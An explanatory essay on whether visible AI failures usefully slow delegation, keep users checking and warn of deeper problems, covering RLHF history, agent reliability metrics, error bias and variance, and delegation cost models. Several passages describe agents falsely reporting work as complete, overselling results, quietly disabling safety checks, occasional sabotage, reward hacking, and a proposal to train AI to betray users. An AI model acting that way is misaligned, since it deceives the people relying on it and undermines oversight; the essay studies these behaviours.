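# Unreliable AI as a brake on adoption and a source of warning signs

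## The argument that AI failures are useful

AI systems still invent facts, and those that act on people's behalf still do things nobody asked them to do. Developers treat both as defects to fix. Some writers on AI safety think these defects also do some good, at least for now, because they slow the spread of a technology that may be more dangerous than it looks, keep people checking its work, and reveal problems while little is at stake. On this view, developers who fix the defects also remove a protection, perhaps without noticing.

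In a hypothetical case, a graduate student asks a chatbot for references on medieval land law and gets eight. Seven are accurate. The eighth names a real historian and a real journal, but shortly before her draft is due, she learns from the library catalogue that the article does not exist. For the next week she checks everything the chatbot gives her, including page numbers, and writes a summary herself that she had planned to leave to the chatbot. The checking turns up a wrong date and a garbled quotation. After a month without another invented reference, she goes back to pasting in the chatbot's output unchecked. If the developer had stopped the chatbot from inventing references before she used it, she would have avoided one bad footnote, but the wrong date and the garbled quotation would have stayed in her draft.

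A university teacher described a milder, real version in Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence “hallucinates”* (2023). The teacher gave ChatGPT essay questions set for students and found the answers impressive, but then noticed misleading generalisations and invented citations credited to established names in the field. The teacher found these errors reassuring because an examiner would catch them, and called them a "safety net", but admitted that a novice could easily have missed them.

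### Terms

The nonexistent article is a hallucination, which is false or invented content that an AI system presents as fact. Oliver Bown calls the word misleading in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Abram Demski (2025) prefers a colleague's term, "confabulation", because the fault is in the system's output and doesn't involve perception. Demski, who works on AI safety, suggests that the problem arises because a language model uses one probability distribution over possible continuations of a text, and nothing in it naturally separates uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about which words come next. For example, a list of eight plausible references is a likely continuation whether or not all eight exist.

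The invented article was a visible failure, an error that the user notices without looking for it or that an ordinary check catches. The wrong date was a silent failure, an error in output that looks finished and passes the ordinary checks. Reliability work is research and engineering that makes a system fail less often or less erratically.

Delegation means handing a task to an AI system, with or without a person reviewing the result. The student delegated a literature search and could inspect what came back. People increasingly delegate to agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task in many steps, without a person directing each one. An agent can take wrong actions as well as write wrong sentences. If told to free up disk space, for example, it might delete the wrong folder. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently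 than ever* (2026) notes that the usual reassurance about keeping "a human in the loop" gets vaguer with agents, because it is no longer clear where in the loop the human is.

An AI agent that deletes the wrong folder might be incompetent, or it might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. An agent that had learned to raise the free-space figure by any means would be misaligned, and greater skill would make the problem worse. Deeper misalignment lies in what a system has learned to pursue, and it can persist after developers train away a particular bad behaviour.

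Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Usually, the model generates several answers to the same request and people say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the first is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. The method rewards answers that look good to the raters, which are often but not always good answers.

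### The premises and the conclusion

With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Visible failures make people and firms delegate less.
2. Visible failures keep users checking, and keep them able to take over when something goes wrong.
3. Visible failures expose problems while the stakes are low.
4. Repairing visible failures removes these effects but not the underlying danger, and nothing else takes their place.

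The conclusion is that only some reliability work has a hidden downside. Premise 4 doesn't apply to repairs that fix the cause of a danger as well as its symptom. It also doesn't apply to most repairs of silent failures, because errors that nobody noticed weren't making anyone more careful.

Each of the first three premises describes a separate benefit, so the argument still holds if one or two of them are false. But premises 1 and 2 can conflict. A firm that gives up on AI after a bad experience delegates less, in line with premise 1, but it then employs nobody with practice in checking AI output, which premise 2 depends on. Premise 1 also depends on the unstated assumption that slower delegation is worth having. If the systems are safe, a firm that holds back only loses the use of them.

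The third premise concerns developers and regulators as well as the user, because they too can learn from a failure that becomes public. It requires the failure to be a warning sign, meaning that the failure is more likely if a more serious problem exists than if it does not. An agent quietly switching off a safety check may well be a warning sign, but an invented footnote may not be if well-behaved and badly behaved models invent footnotes equally often.

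The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which claims that the repair ends the caution, that the danger remains, and that no audit, test or rule replaces the caution. If the danger went away, there would be nothing left to protect against, and if an audit, test or rule replaced the caution, it would provide the protection instead.

The argument has a weaker and a stronger version, and people who dispute it often have different versions in mind. Let B be everything gained from a piece of reliability work, including errors avoided, hours saved and any real reduction in danger. Let L be the protection lost when visible failures disappear, and R the part of L that deliberate measures restore. The work is then worth B − (L − R).

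The weak form is only that L − R is greater than zero, so an honest account of the work should include it as a drawback. The strong form is that L − R is greater than B, so it would be better not to do the work. If B is 100 and L − R is 5 on a common scale, the weak form is true and the work should still go ahead. The strong form also depends on what other developers do. If a rival makes the same repair six months later, a developer who abstains gains at most six months of protection, and L shrinks accordingly.

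### Where the pieces come from

Nobody seems to have published the four premises as a single argument. It combines claims from different writers, who are each responsible only for their own.

The oldest parts of the argument come from a dispute in 2022 and 2023 over whether safety researchers should have developed RLHF at all. Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, recounts the history in *What just happened?* (2026). Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and other researchers concerned with safety began with agents learning simple behaviours in toy environments. The work then moved to language models and culminated in InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. The researchers had justified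 RLHF as a first step towards supervising systems too capable for people to check unaided. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used the same kind of training and, by Ngo's account, grew faster than any previous product.

Critics complained that RLHF had turned language models from a curiosity into something people would pay for, which attracted money and competitors. They also complained that training on human approval makes the remaining problems harder to see. John Wentworth had argued this in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), before ChatGPT came out.

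Michael Nielsen (2023) argued in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that AI would still be getting minor mentions deep inside the newspaper if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, which was posting racist abuse within a day of its release. He compared practical alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. If such bombs exploded at random, nobody would build them, and there would be no nuclear threat. His argument applies premise 1 to a whole industry, because unruly behaviour deters customers and investors, and fixing it removes that deterrent.

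Christiano defended the work on RLHF, arguing in passages Ngo quotes that holding it back would at best have created an overhang, a gap between what AI systems can do and what people use them for, which may later close abruptly. He also thought that ordinary training on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect as ChatGPT did. Ngo doubts this, and points to the InstructGPT comparison and to Sydney, the Bing chatbot Microsoft released in early 2023, which he says had no RLHF and produced "fairly unhinged" outputs. People who agree on the history still give different estimates of how much RLHF sped up AI as a whole.

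Neither critic holds the strong form of the argument. Asked by himself whether he opposes practical alignment work, Nielsen answers "Not exactly". He sees a dilemma, because safe systems may require such work but it also hastens dangerous ones. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) later argued that much alignment work, though well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Ngo says he isn't confident that the acceleration was bad for the world. He instead criticises researchers who achieved the opposite of their stated aims and explained it away.

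This dispute also bears only indirectly on the argument about failures. RLHF made chatbots responsive and mostly polite, but it did not stop them inventing references, as the teacher in Prospect found a year after ChatGPT's release. The effects of reducing rudeness are some evidence about the effects of eliminating hallucination, but only by analogy, and RLHF changed a great deal about the product at once.

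Premise 2, the claim about checking, comes from a prediction in Axios that if AI becomes accurate enough often enough, people might stop fact-checking altogether. They would then miss errors in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries.

The clearest source for premise 3 is an exchange between programmers. Simon Willison (2025) argued that hallucinations are the least dangerous mistakes in AI-written code, because a program that calls an invented function stops with an error as soon as someone runs it. He considered mistakes that produce no error more dangerous. Chris Krycho, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”*, agreed but drew a different lesson. He called an invented function a "smell", programmers' slang for a surface sign of a deeper problem, and argued that it justifies suspicion of the rest of the code. Neither man was writing about catastrophic risk, and applying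 the idea to flaws in what an AI system has learned to pursue, rather than to bugs in a program, is a large extrapolation.

Premise 4 comes partly from Wentworth's worry about hidden problems. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an overview of one writer's intuitions, gives it more recent and more moderate support. It says that newer models are better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes that come with their greater capability. If that is right, the danger that remains after a repair need not be the original danger left unfixed. Each action may be safer than before while the total risk grows, because people entrust the system with more.

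*Would more dangerous AI be safer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest to making the whole argument. It starts from the premise that current AI is so helpful and trustworthy that people grow complacent, see less need to check its output than they would a human's, and give it more and more responsibility, while nobody knows whether its underlying values match how it behaves. This covers the parts of the argument about delegation, checking and the persistence of danger. The post says much less about failures as evidence, and its remedy goes well beyond leaving defects alone.

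### Two claims it is easily confused with

The argument assumes that AI can do serious harm, because premise 4 is that there is a danger and that it remains after the failures are repaired. Some people instead hear the argument as a claim that AI is too weak to be dangerous, since a system that gets footnotes wrong could hardly threaten anyone. But if AI were too weak to do serious harm, its failures would only be a nuisance and the case for repairing them would be overwhelming.

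Demski's essay argues nearly the opposite, that safety researchers should work to reduce hallucinations and other "slop", meaning plausible, low-quality output. He fears that an AI company will ask its models how to keep a much more powerful successor safe, receive a convincing wrong answer, and go ahead. A commenter objected that AI that produces slop just doesn't work very well, and asked why its ideas for improving itself wouldn't be equally worthless. Demski replied that a company can quickly test whether a proposed improvement has an immediate benefit and discard those that don't, but long-term effects are much harder to check. An error-prone system could therefore still be dangerous, because it could be good at making AI stronger but bad at making it safe.

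That reply seems right, if incomplete, and it distinguishes error from weakness. It also shows that the argument is limited, because Demski worries about convincing errors, which don't protect anyone.

The argument can also be confused with the proposal that developers should make AI worse on purpose. *Would more dangerous AI be safer* raises that proposal, asking what would happen if developers trained AI systems to betray or sabotage their users occasionally, but often enough that most users would experience it. The idea is modelled on two examples. Netflix shuts down parts of its own service at random so that engineers build the rest to cope, and the Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman removed signs and kerbs so that drivers, unsure of the rules, would slow down and look at one another. The post concedes that such training would not make the systems themselves safer and that no company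 would do it.

Even the strong form of the argument recommends only leaving certain repairs undone, not adding faults. Planted faults would also be less useful than natural ones. If a developer trained a model to betray its users, the betrayal might well make them wary, so premises 1 and 2 could still hold. But premise 3 fails, because the developer can plant the same betrayal in a sound model as in an unsound one, so nobody can tell from seeing it which of the two they have.

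## Kinds of failure: visible or silent, erratic or systematic

A natural failure helps the argument only if someone sees it and it means something. Its meaning depends partly on whether the same error repeats. Suppose an office gives an agent the same expense claim to file on ten different days. If the agent charges the wrong budget on three days, a different one each time, the failure is erratic, because it changes from run to run. If it wrongly charges the travel budget on all ten days, the failure is systematic, because the error is the same each time.

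A systematic failure must have a consistent cause, so it is usually better evidence than an erratic one about what a system has learned. The cause may still be ordinary, such as an outdated line in the agent's instructions. An erratic failure mostly shows that the system can't do the task reliably.

Either kind can be visible or silent:

| | Erratic | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | A coding agent's program crashes on two runs out of five, with a different error message each time. | A coding agent always calls a function that no longer exists, so the program always stops. |
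| Silent | An agent copying a long table gets one figure wrong, a different one on each run. | A maintenance assistant always retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current. |

The maintenance example adapts one in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026). In that version, a technician accepts the outdated procedure and does the wrong thing, although no single part of the system appears to have failed.

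Erratic silent failures are fairly easy to expose, because the user can run the task twice and compare the results. If an agent miscopies the table on one run in five and never makes the same mistake twice, two runs will disagree 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²), and every error will cause a disagreement. If the error is systematic, the two runs will agree, so someone has to check the output against an outside standard, such as the current manual. The failures developers could learn most from can therefore be the hardest to find. This is a problem for an argument that relies on people noticing failures without looking for them.

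### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Developers usually test an agent on a standard set of tasks, called a benchmark, and report its accuracy, the share of tasks it gets right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows a broader idea, reliability, from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. Reliability in this sense concerns how an agent fails rather than how often, and the paper divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

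To measure consistency, they ran every task five times under the same conditions. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)². Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures only agreement between runs. They also compared the agent's actions, their order, and the resources it used. The same group told the US standards agency, in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), that consistency helps engineers, who can work on a fixed set of tasks that an agent always fails but can't target failures that fall on different tasks each time.

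The robustness tests made tools fail at random one time in five, changed the format of dates and data fields, and reworded the instructions. Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under one of these disturbances divided by its ordinary accuracy.

To measure predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, for example if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all. If it solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence in every one, its confidence doesn't help identify the 20% it got wrong.

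To measure safety, a language model read the record of each run, looked for rule violations such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, and graded the harm. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is kept separate because averaging it in could hide a rare disaster.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service, leaving out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

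In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' average accuracy across τ-bench and GAIA ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their average reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Reliability also depends on the task. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* gives that model a consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

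causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* gives yearly gains on GAIA of about 0.21 for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability, for an earlier version of the study. Those rates predate the newest models and a correction to the consistency formula. The old formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed at all.

The two ranges differ partly because robustness was already close to its maximum and had little room to rise. But the components also suggest that the real gain in reliability may be smaller than the overall score implies. Between the least and the most accurate agent, consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.77, robustness from 0.92 to 0.97, and predictability from 0.43 to 0.81, so predictability accounts for almost four-fifths of the difference in the overall score.

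That component is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and the result, with success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that reported 90% confidence after every task would score about 0.32 if it got 16.7% of its tasks right and 0.83 if it got 80% right, although its confidence would be equally uninformative in both cases. So some of the measured gain in reliability could be the gain in accuracy counted again.

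In *New Paper*, three of the researchers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, give reasons why they might be wrong to expect reliability to remain a barrier. One is that reliability could be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. On a straight-line projection of their early results, agents would be fully reliable in three years. They doubt that progress will be linear, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also think that an agent working alone where the stakes are high would need at least 99.9% accuracy before it stopped mattering how it fails.

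If they are right, the erratic failures that make people hesitate won't disappear just because accuracy rises. But their consistency score doesn't measure whether a user would notice a failure.

### Bias and variance

The Princeton formula for consistent outcomes, (2p − 1)², depends only on whether each run passes or fails, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers scores the same as one that gives the same wrong answer five times. To tell these two cases apart, statisticians split error into bias, how far the average answer lies from the truth, and variance, how widely the answers scatter around their average.

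Suppose two agents each have to read a total of £100 from an invoice. The first enters £110 every time, which gives it a squared bias of 100 and a variance of zero. The second enters £90 half the time and £110 the other half, so its average is correct, and it has a bias of zero and a variance of 100. Both have an average squared error of 100, but taking the mean of many runs would remove only the second agent's error.

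Most real cases are partly systematic and partly erratic. If the correct amount is £100 and an agent enters £104, £104, £112 and £112, its average entry is £108, so its squared bias is 64 and its variance is 16. Its average squared error is the sum, 80, and variance makes up a fifth of it.

When an agent either passes or fails a task, splitting its error into bias and variance makes rarer failures on that task look more erratic as a matter of arithmetic. If success is scored as 0, failure as 1, and q is the probability of failure, the squared bias is q², the variance is q(1 − q), and the total is q. Variance's share of the total is therefore 1 − q. That share is 10% for an agent that fails nine times in ten, and rises to 90% if the agent improves until it fails once in ten.

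### Are failures on harder tasks more erratic?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to ask whether very capable AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when all of a model's error is consistent, to 1, when none of it is.

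The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally sampling at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's own attitudes to things such as being shut down. For software, they recorded which automatic tests the repaired code passed and split the squared error into bias and variance. For multiple choice, they used a related formula based on probabilities. Free-text questions about shutdown have no agreed correct answer from which to measure bias, so they measured only how much the answers varied. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently in nearly every sample.

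The clearest result is that the more reasoning a model wrote out before answering, or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Hard questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so to control for difficulty, the answers to each question were split at the median amount of reasoning. The longer answers were much more incoherent than the shorter ones but about as accurate, so the arithmetic of rare failures can't easily explain the difference.

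Model size had a less uniform effect. Among the Qwen3 models tested, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but more erratic on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The errors on easy questions may become more consistent because larger models stop making occasional slips and are left with a few questions they always get wrong.

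They also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The models learned where the lowest point was before they learned to keep moving towards it.

Averaging several answers reduced the variance roughly in proportion to their number but did not change the bias. However, an agent can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

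Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, many failures would be dangerous but poor evidence of deeper misalignment, which would weaken premise 3.

The evidence for that conclusion is limited, most seriously because the paper's tasks had clear right answers and the researchers believe the models had been trained towards roughly what the tasks measured. Where developers train a model towards the wrong target, the researchers expect the bias from that target to dominate as other errors shrink. The results therefore provide little evidence about the case that most worries people who fear misalignment. The researchers recommend more work on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the task was meant to achieve.

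The measure can also make purposeful behaviour look random. If an agent sabotages its work on one run in a hundred, the formula for pass-or-fail tasks classes 99% of its error as variance, even if every act of sabotage serves the same goal. An agent that hides its mistakes in five different ways would also look incoherent if only its outputs were compared. And because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, a model can become more incoherent while making fewer errors, both erratic and systematic.

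A test by the data company Toloka suggests the opposite. In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, agents doing routine office tasks tended to give the same wrong answer when they tried again, and models from rival developers failed the same tasks in the same way. Toloka was reporting on its own benchmark, so the result deserves some caution. Both findings could still be right, since an agent that misreads a company's refund policy will make the same mistake every time, but one doing a long calculation can go wrong at many different steps.

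### What remains when errors become rarer

Reducing a model's total errors can increase the share that are silent. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in every thousand answers, 15 visible and 5 silent, and its developer reduces these to 1 visible and 3 silent. There are fewer silent errors than before, but their share of the total has risen from 25% to 75%. The new model is plainly better for anyone who doesn't check its answers. But users now see one error instead of 15, so they have much less reason to suspect the three silent ones.

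There is some reason to expect visible errors to disappear before silent ones. Users complain about the errors they notice, and developers can repair only what they know about. Training on human ratings also tends to remove visible errors first, because raters can't mark down mistakes they miss.

Axios reported in May 2026 that AI tools might be hallucinating less, but gave no rates. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist who also runs an AI company, told the outlet that fewer hallucinations comforted him no more than learning that most of an iceberg is under water. The report's examples fit his worry about hidden errors. Medical notes drafted by AI often left out details such as how long a patient's symptoms had lasted, and omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. Invented or misattributed quotations also got into *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect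 on reality. These cases show that careful people can miss errors, but not that a growing share of errors goes unnoticed.

The Princeton figures for discrimination come closer to measuring this. They give the probability that an agent reports more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. In Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA*, the most accurate agent (79.2% of answers right) scores 0.57, the lowest of the fifteen, while the least accurate (12.9%) scores 0.73. The four most accurate agents average 0.68 and the other eleven 0.74. One would expect this pattern if easily recognized failures disappear first, leaving those that look like successes.

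But the pattern is loose, and one of the four most accurate agents is among the best at discriminating. On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved in newer models, though from a very low level. Faulty answer keys could also produce the GAIA pattern, because a strong agent that is confident in a right answer looks confidently wrong when the key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues saw predictability improve almost everywhere when they removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench.

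The discrimination scores make it plausible that the remaining errors are becoming harder to notice, but they don't establish it, because they are based on the agent's confidence and not on whether people catch the errors. A reviewer may spot an absurd answer even if the agent was 95% confident in it. A direct test would mix errors from an older and a newer model with correct work, give it all to the same reviewers, and compare how many of each model's errors they caught.

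### Hard cases

Some failures need a closer look before they can be placed in the table. Suppose a firm asks an agent to move 400 customer records to a new database, and the agent moves 380 and reports that it has finished. The failure is visible if someone at the firm routinely counts the records afterwards. Otherwise it is silent until a customer complains.

The agent may miss different records each time, which is an erratic failure, but report success every time, which is a systematic one. The false reports are the better candidate for a warning sign, because they may mean that the agent has learned to make its work look complete. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has described agents that oversell their work, and Toloka found that agents reported success whether or not they had succeeded. If the developer fixes only the transfer, nobody will notice the false reporting until another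 job goes wrong.

Whether a bug is visible or silent can depend on the expertise of the person looking at it. Suppose an agent writes code that encrypts passwords with a key an attacker could guess. The program runs and passes its tests. A security engineer might see the flaw within a minute, but the shop owner who asked for the program never would. Similarly, the teacher in Prospect caught invented citations that a novice could have missed.

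So a failure is visible only to particular people using particular checks. Premises 1 and 2 hold only if whoever delegates or reviews the work notices the failure. For premise 3, it is enough that one expert somewhere recognises the problem and reports it. Security researchers may already be discussing a flaw while the owner remains as confident as before.

Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound. Even an expert may see nothing wrong with such an output. If two errors in a bridge calculation happen to cancel, the calculated load is right, and comparing it with the true figure would not reveal the errors. The same method will give the wrong load for a bridge where the errors don't cancel.

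Even an error that takes no special knowledge to spot can get through if nobody checks for it. Pan and colleagues cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained nonexistent references and an invented court quotation, apparently produced by AI. Anyone who looked up the references could have found the problem. Visible failures can therefore become less common even if the model doesn't change. A firm that stops looking up references, or replaces its security engineers with generalists, will notice fewer errors in the same output.

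## Whether failures slow the handing over of work

A firm that sees an AI system make mistakes has to decide whether to use it and, if so, whether to pay someone to check the results. According to Premise 1, visible failures make firms delegate less. A short calculation shows how much failures should reduce delegation by a firm that only wants to keep its costs down.

### A model of delegation

Suppose an insurance office needs summaries of its claim files. A clerk can write one without error for $60. An AI system can write one for almost nothing, but it makes a serious error in a fraction q of the files, and each uncaught error costs the office L = $1,000. (Earlier, L stood for lost protection.) A reviewer costs c = $20 a file and catches d = 80% of the errors, which cost nothing extra to correct.

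Unreviewed work costs qL a file on average. Reviewed work costs c + q(1 − d)L, because the office pays the reviewer and still bears the losses from errors the reviewer misses. Review costs c and saves qdL, so it saves money overall only when q is above c/(dL), which is 20/800, or 2.5%. Reviewed AI work costs more than the clerk once q passes 20%.

| AI error rate | Cheapest choice | Cost per file | Files with an uncaught error |
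|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Clerk | $60 | 0% |
| 10% | AI with review | $40 | 2% |
| 5% | AI with review | $30 | 1% |
| 3% | AI with review | $26 | 0.6% |
| 2% | AI alone | $20 | 2% |
| 1% | AI alone | $10 | 1% |
| 0.5% | AI alone | $5 | 0.5% |

If the developer cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%, the office stops paying for review. It saves $20 a file in review and loses $10 more to errors, so its total cost falls from $30 to $20 a file. But the share of files with an uncaught error rises from 1% to 2%, so people who rely on the summaries encounter twice as many errors as before, even though the AI makes fewer than half as many. They will be no better off than before until the AI's own error rate falls below 1%.

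This result depends on which errors remain. Suppose 5% of files originally had an error, the reviewer always caught the errors in 4% and always missed those in the other 1%, and the developer removes only the errors the reviewer caught. Then 1% of files have an uncaught error both before and after the repair, so dropping the review does no harm. The repair does harm only if review would have caught some of the remaining errors, as the student's checking caught a wrong date as well as an invented article.

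The office also has to estimate the error rate, q, from the errors it notices. If the true rate is 5% but the office notices fewer than half of the errors, it will estimate a rate below 2.5% and stop the review. It will then unknowingly lose $50 a file, compared with $30 if it had kept reviewing. If most failures go unnoticed, even a firm that bears all its own losses will stop reviewing too early.

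### When other people bear the loss

Many firms don't bear all the losses they cause. Suppose the office bears only $200 of each $1,000 loss, and the people whose claims it mishandles bear the other $800. Review then saves the office money only when the error rate is above 20/(0.8 × 200), or 12.5%. At an error rate of 10%, the office skips review, because unreviewed work costs it $20 a file and reviewed work $24. Once the claimants' losses are included, unreviewed work is the most expensive of the three options, at $100 a file, compared with $60 for the clerk and $40 for reviewed work.

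The argument is mostly about dangers to the public, and a user may bear only a tiny share of the loss. A user's caution is therefore a poor guide to how much caution is needed.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, find the same split between a worker and an employer. Their worker chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check, and redoes the task by hand after catching an error. The worker's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, so it is best to delegate everything or nothing. As in the simple model, the worker does the task by hand, delegates with checks or delegates without them, and a tiny change in the AI or in the worker's skill can cause an abrupt switch. The switch becomes gradual if each further bit of delegation burdens the worker more than the last.

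Better AI can leave the employer worse off. In the paper's illustrative figures, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The worker succeeds on 75% of tasks by hand. A worker who can't spot AI errors at all and who spends 1 unit of effort doing the task by hand gets 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5. Delegating to an AI that succeeds 65% of the time gives 3.1, so the worker keeps the task. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating gives 3.8 and the worker hands the task over, which lowers the employer's success rate from 75% to 70%. The worker still prefers to delegate because it saves effort and the employer bears most of the loss from the extra failures.

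To show how the model could use real data, Huang and colleagues took the records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician matched them in 15 but took about a third less time. The AI alone matched them in 14 cases. A difference of two cases for one clinician proves nothing, and the researchers don't present it as a test of the model. It does illustrate the trade-off the model describes, where a worker saves time and the results get slightly worse.

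### Why long tasks need very low error rates

AI agents fail more often on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. If any failure ruins the whole task, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

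Ord built on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. If the hazard is constant, the horizon for any other success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times as long. The 80% horizon is then about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700.

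These ratios convert the insurance office's error rates into task lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Under a constant hazard, it would have an error rate of 20% on tasks of about 19 minutes and 2.5% on tasks of about 2 minutes. An office with the same costs would therefore let it do tasks of up to about 2 minutes unreviewed and tasks of up to about 19 minutes with review. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the limits would be about 22 minutes and a little over three hours. Longer tasks also cost more to do by hand and to review, so the real limits would be higher, but the longest task an agent could do unreviewed would still be a small fraction of its 50% horizon.

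Ord also calculated that agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%, based on METR's estimate at the time that horizons doubled every seven months. METR has since measured faster growth. If horizons double every four months, the lag is about two years.

The measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model predicts 19 minutes and METR measured 15, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across models, while a constant hazard implies they would be about three times shorter. METR also warned that it had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at success rates as high as 95%.

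Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a formula that lets the hazard change during a task. Its shape parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant and below 1 if it falls. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model (between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones) and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A falling hazard means agents do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than he had thought. With a shape of 0.6, the 99% horizon is only about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, and the two-year lag grows to more than three years.

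However, METR's own curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times longer. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". Nobody can yet say with much confidence how long tasks can get before an agent fails 1% of them, which is the sort of error rate at which firms would stop reviewing its work.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that such curves can't show how the hazard changes within a task. Suppose half the tasks in a test carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%. Nearly all of the agent's successes on long tasks will come from the safer half, so the hazard appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

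Zhao's remedy is to run each task twice. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does, because the agent faces two hours of risk either way. If both succeed more often than that, the hazard must be higher in the second hour. METR's data on five leading models show this pattern in an earlier version of its tests, but in a later version the answer depends on how METR obtained its human times. The method also assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. For a firm deciding whether to delegate one-hour tasks, the overall success rate matters more than this dispute, but the dispute matters more for deciding when a person should check on an agent at work.

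A low success rate doesn't by itself stop people from delegating work to AI. Suppose a programmer can do a job by hand for $60 or let an agent try first for $5, and half the time the agent's program won't start. Trying the agent first costs $5 plus half of $60, or $35 on average. The programmer sees each failure at once and loses only $5 on it. Failures that go unnoticed do more damage, so visible ones should deter a careful user mainly because they suggest there are unnoticed ones too.

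### Caution after failures

People may react to visible errors more strongly than they should under the cost model. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this tendency algorithm aversion in 2015. Their participants could stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, for example about how well business-school applicants would do as students. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. The experiments directly support premise 1, but the participants learned the right answer after each forecast, whereas most chatbot users learn it only if they check.

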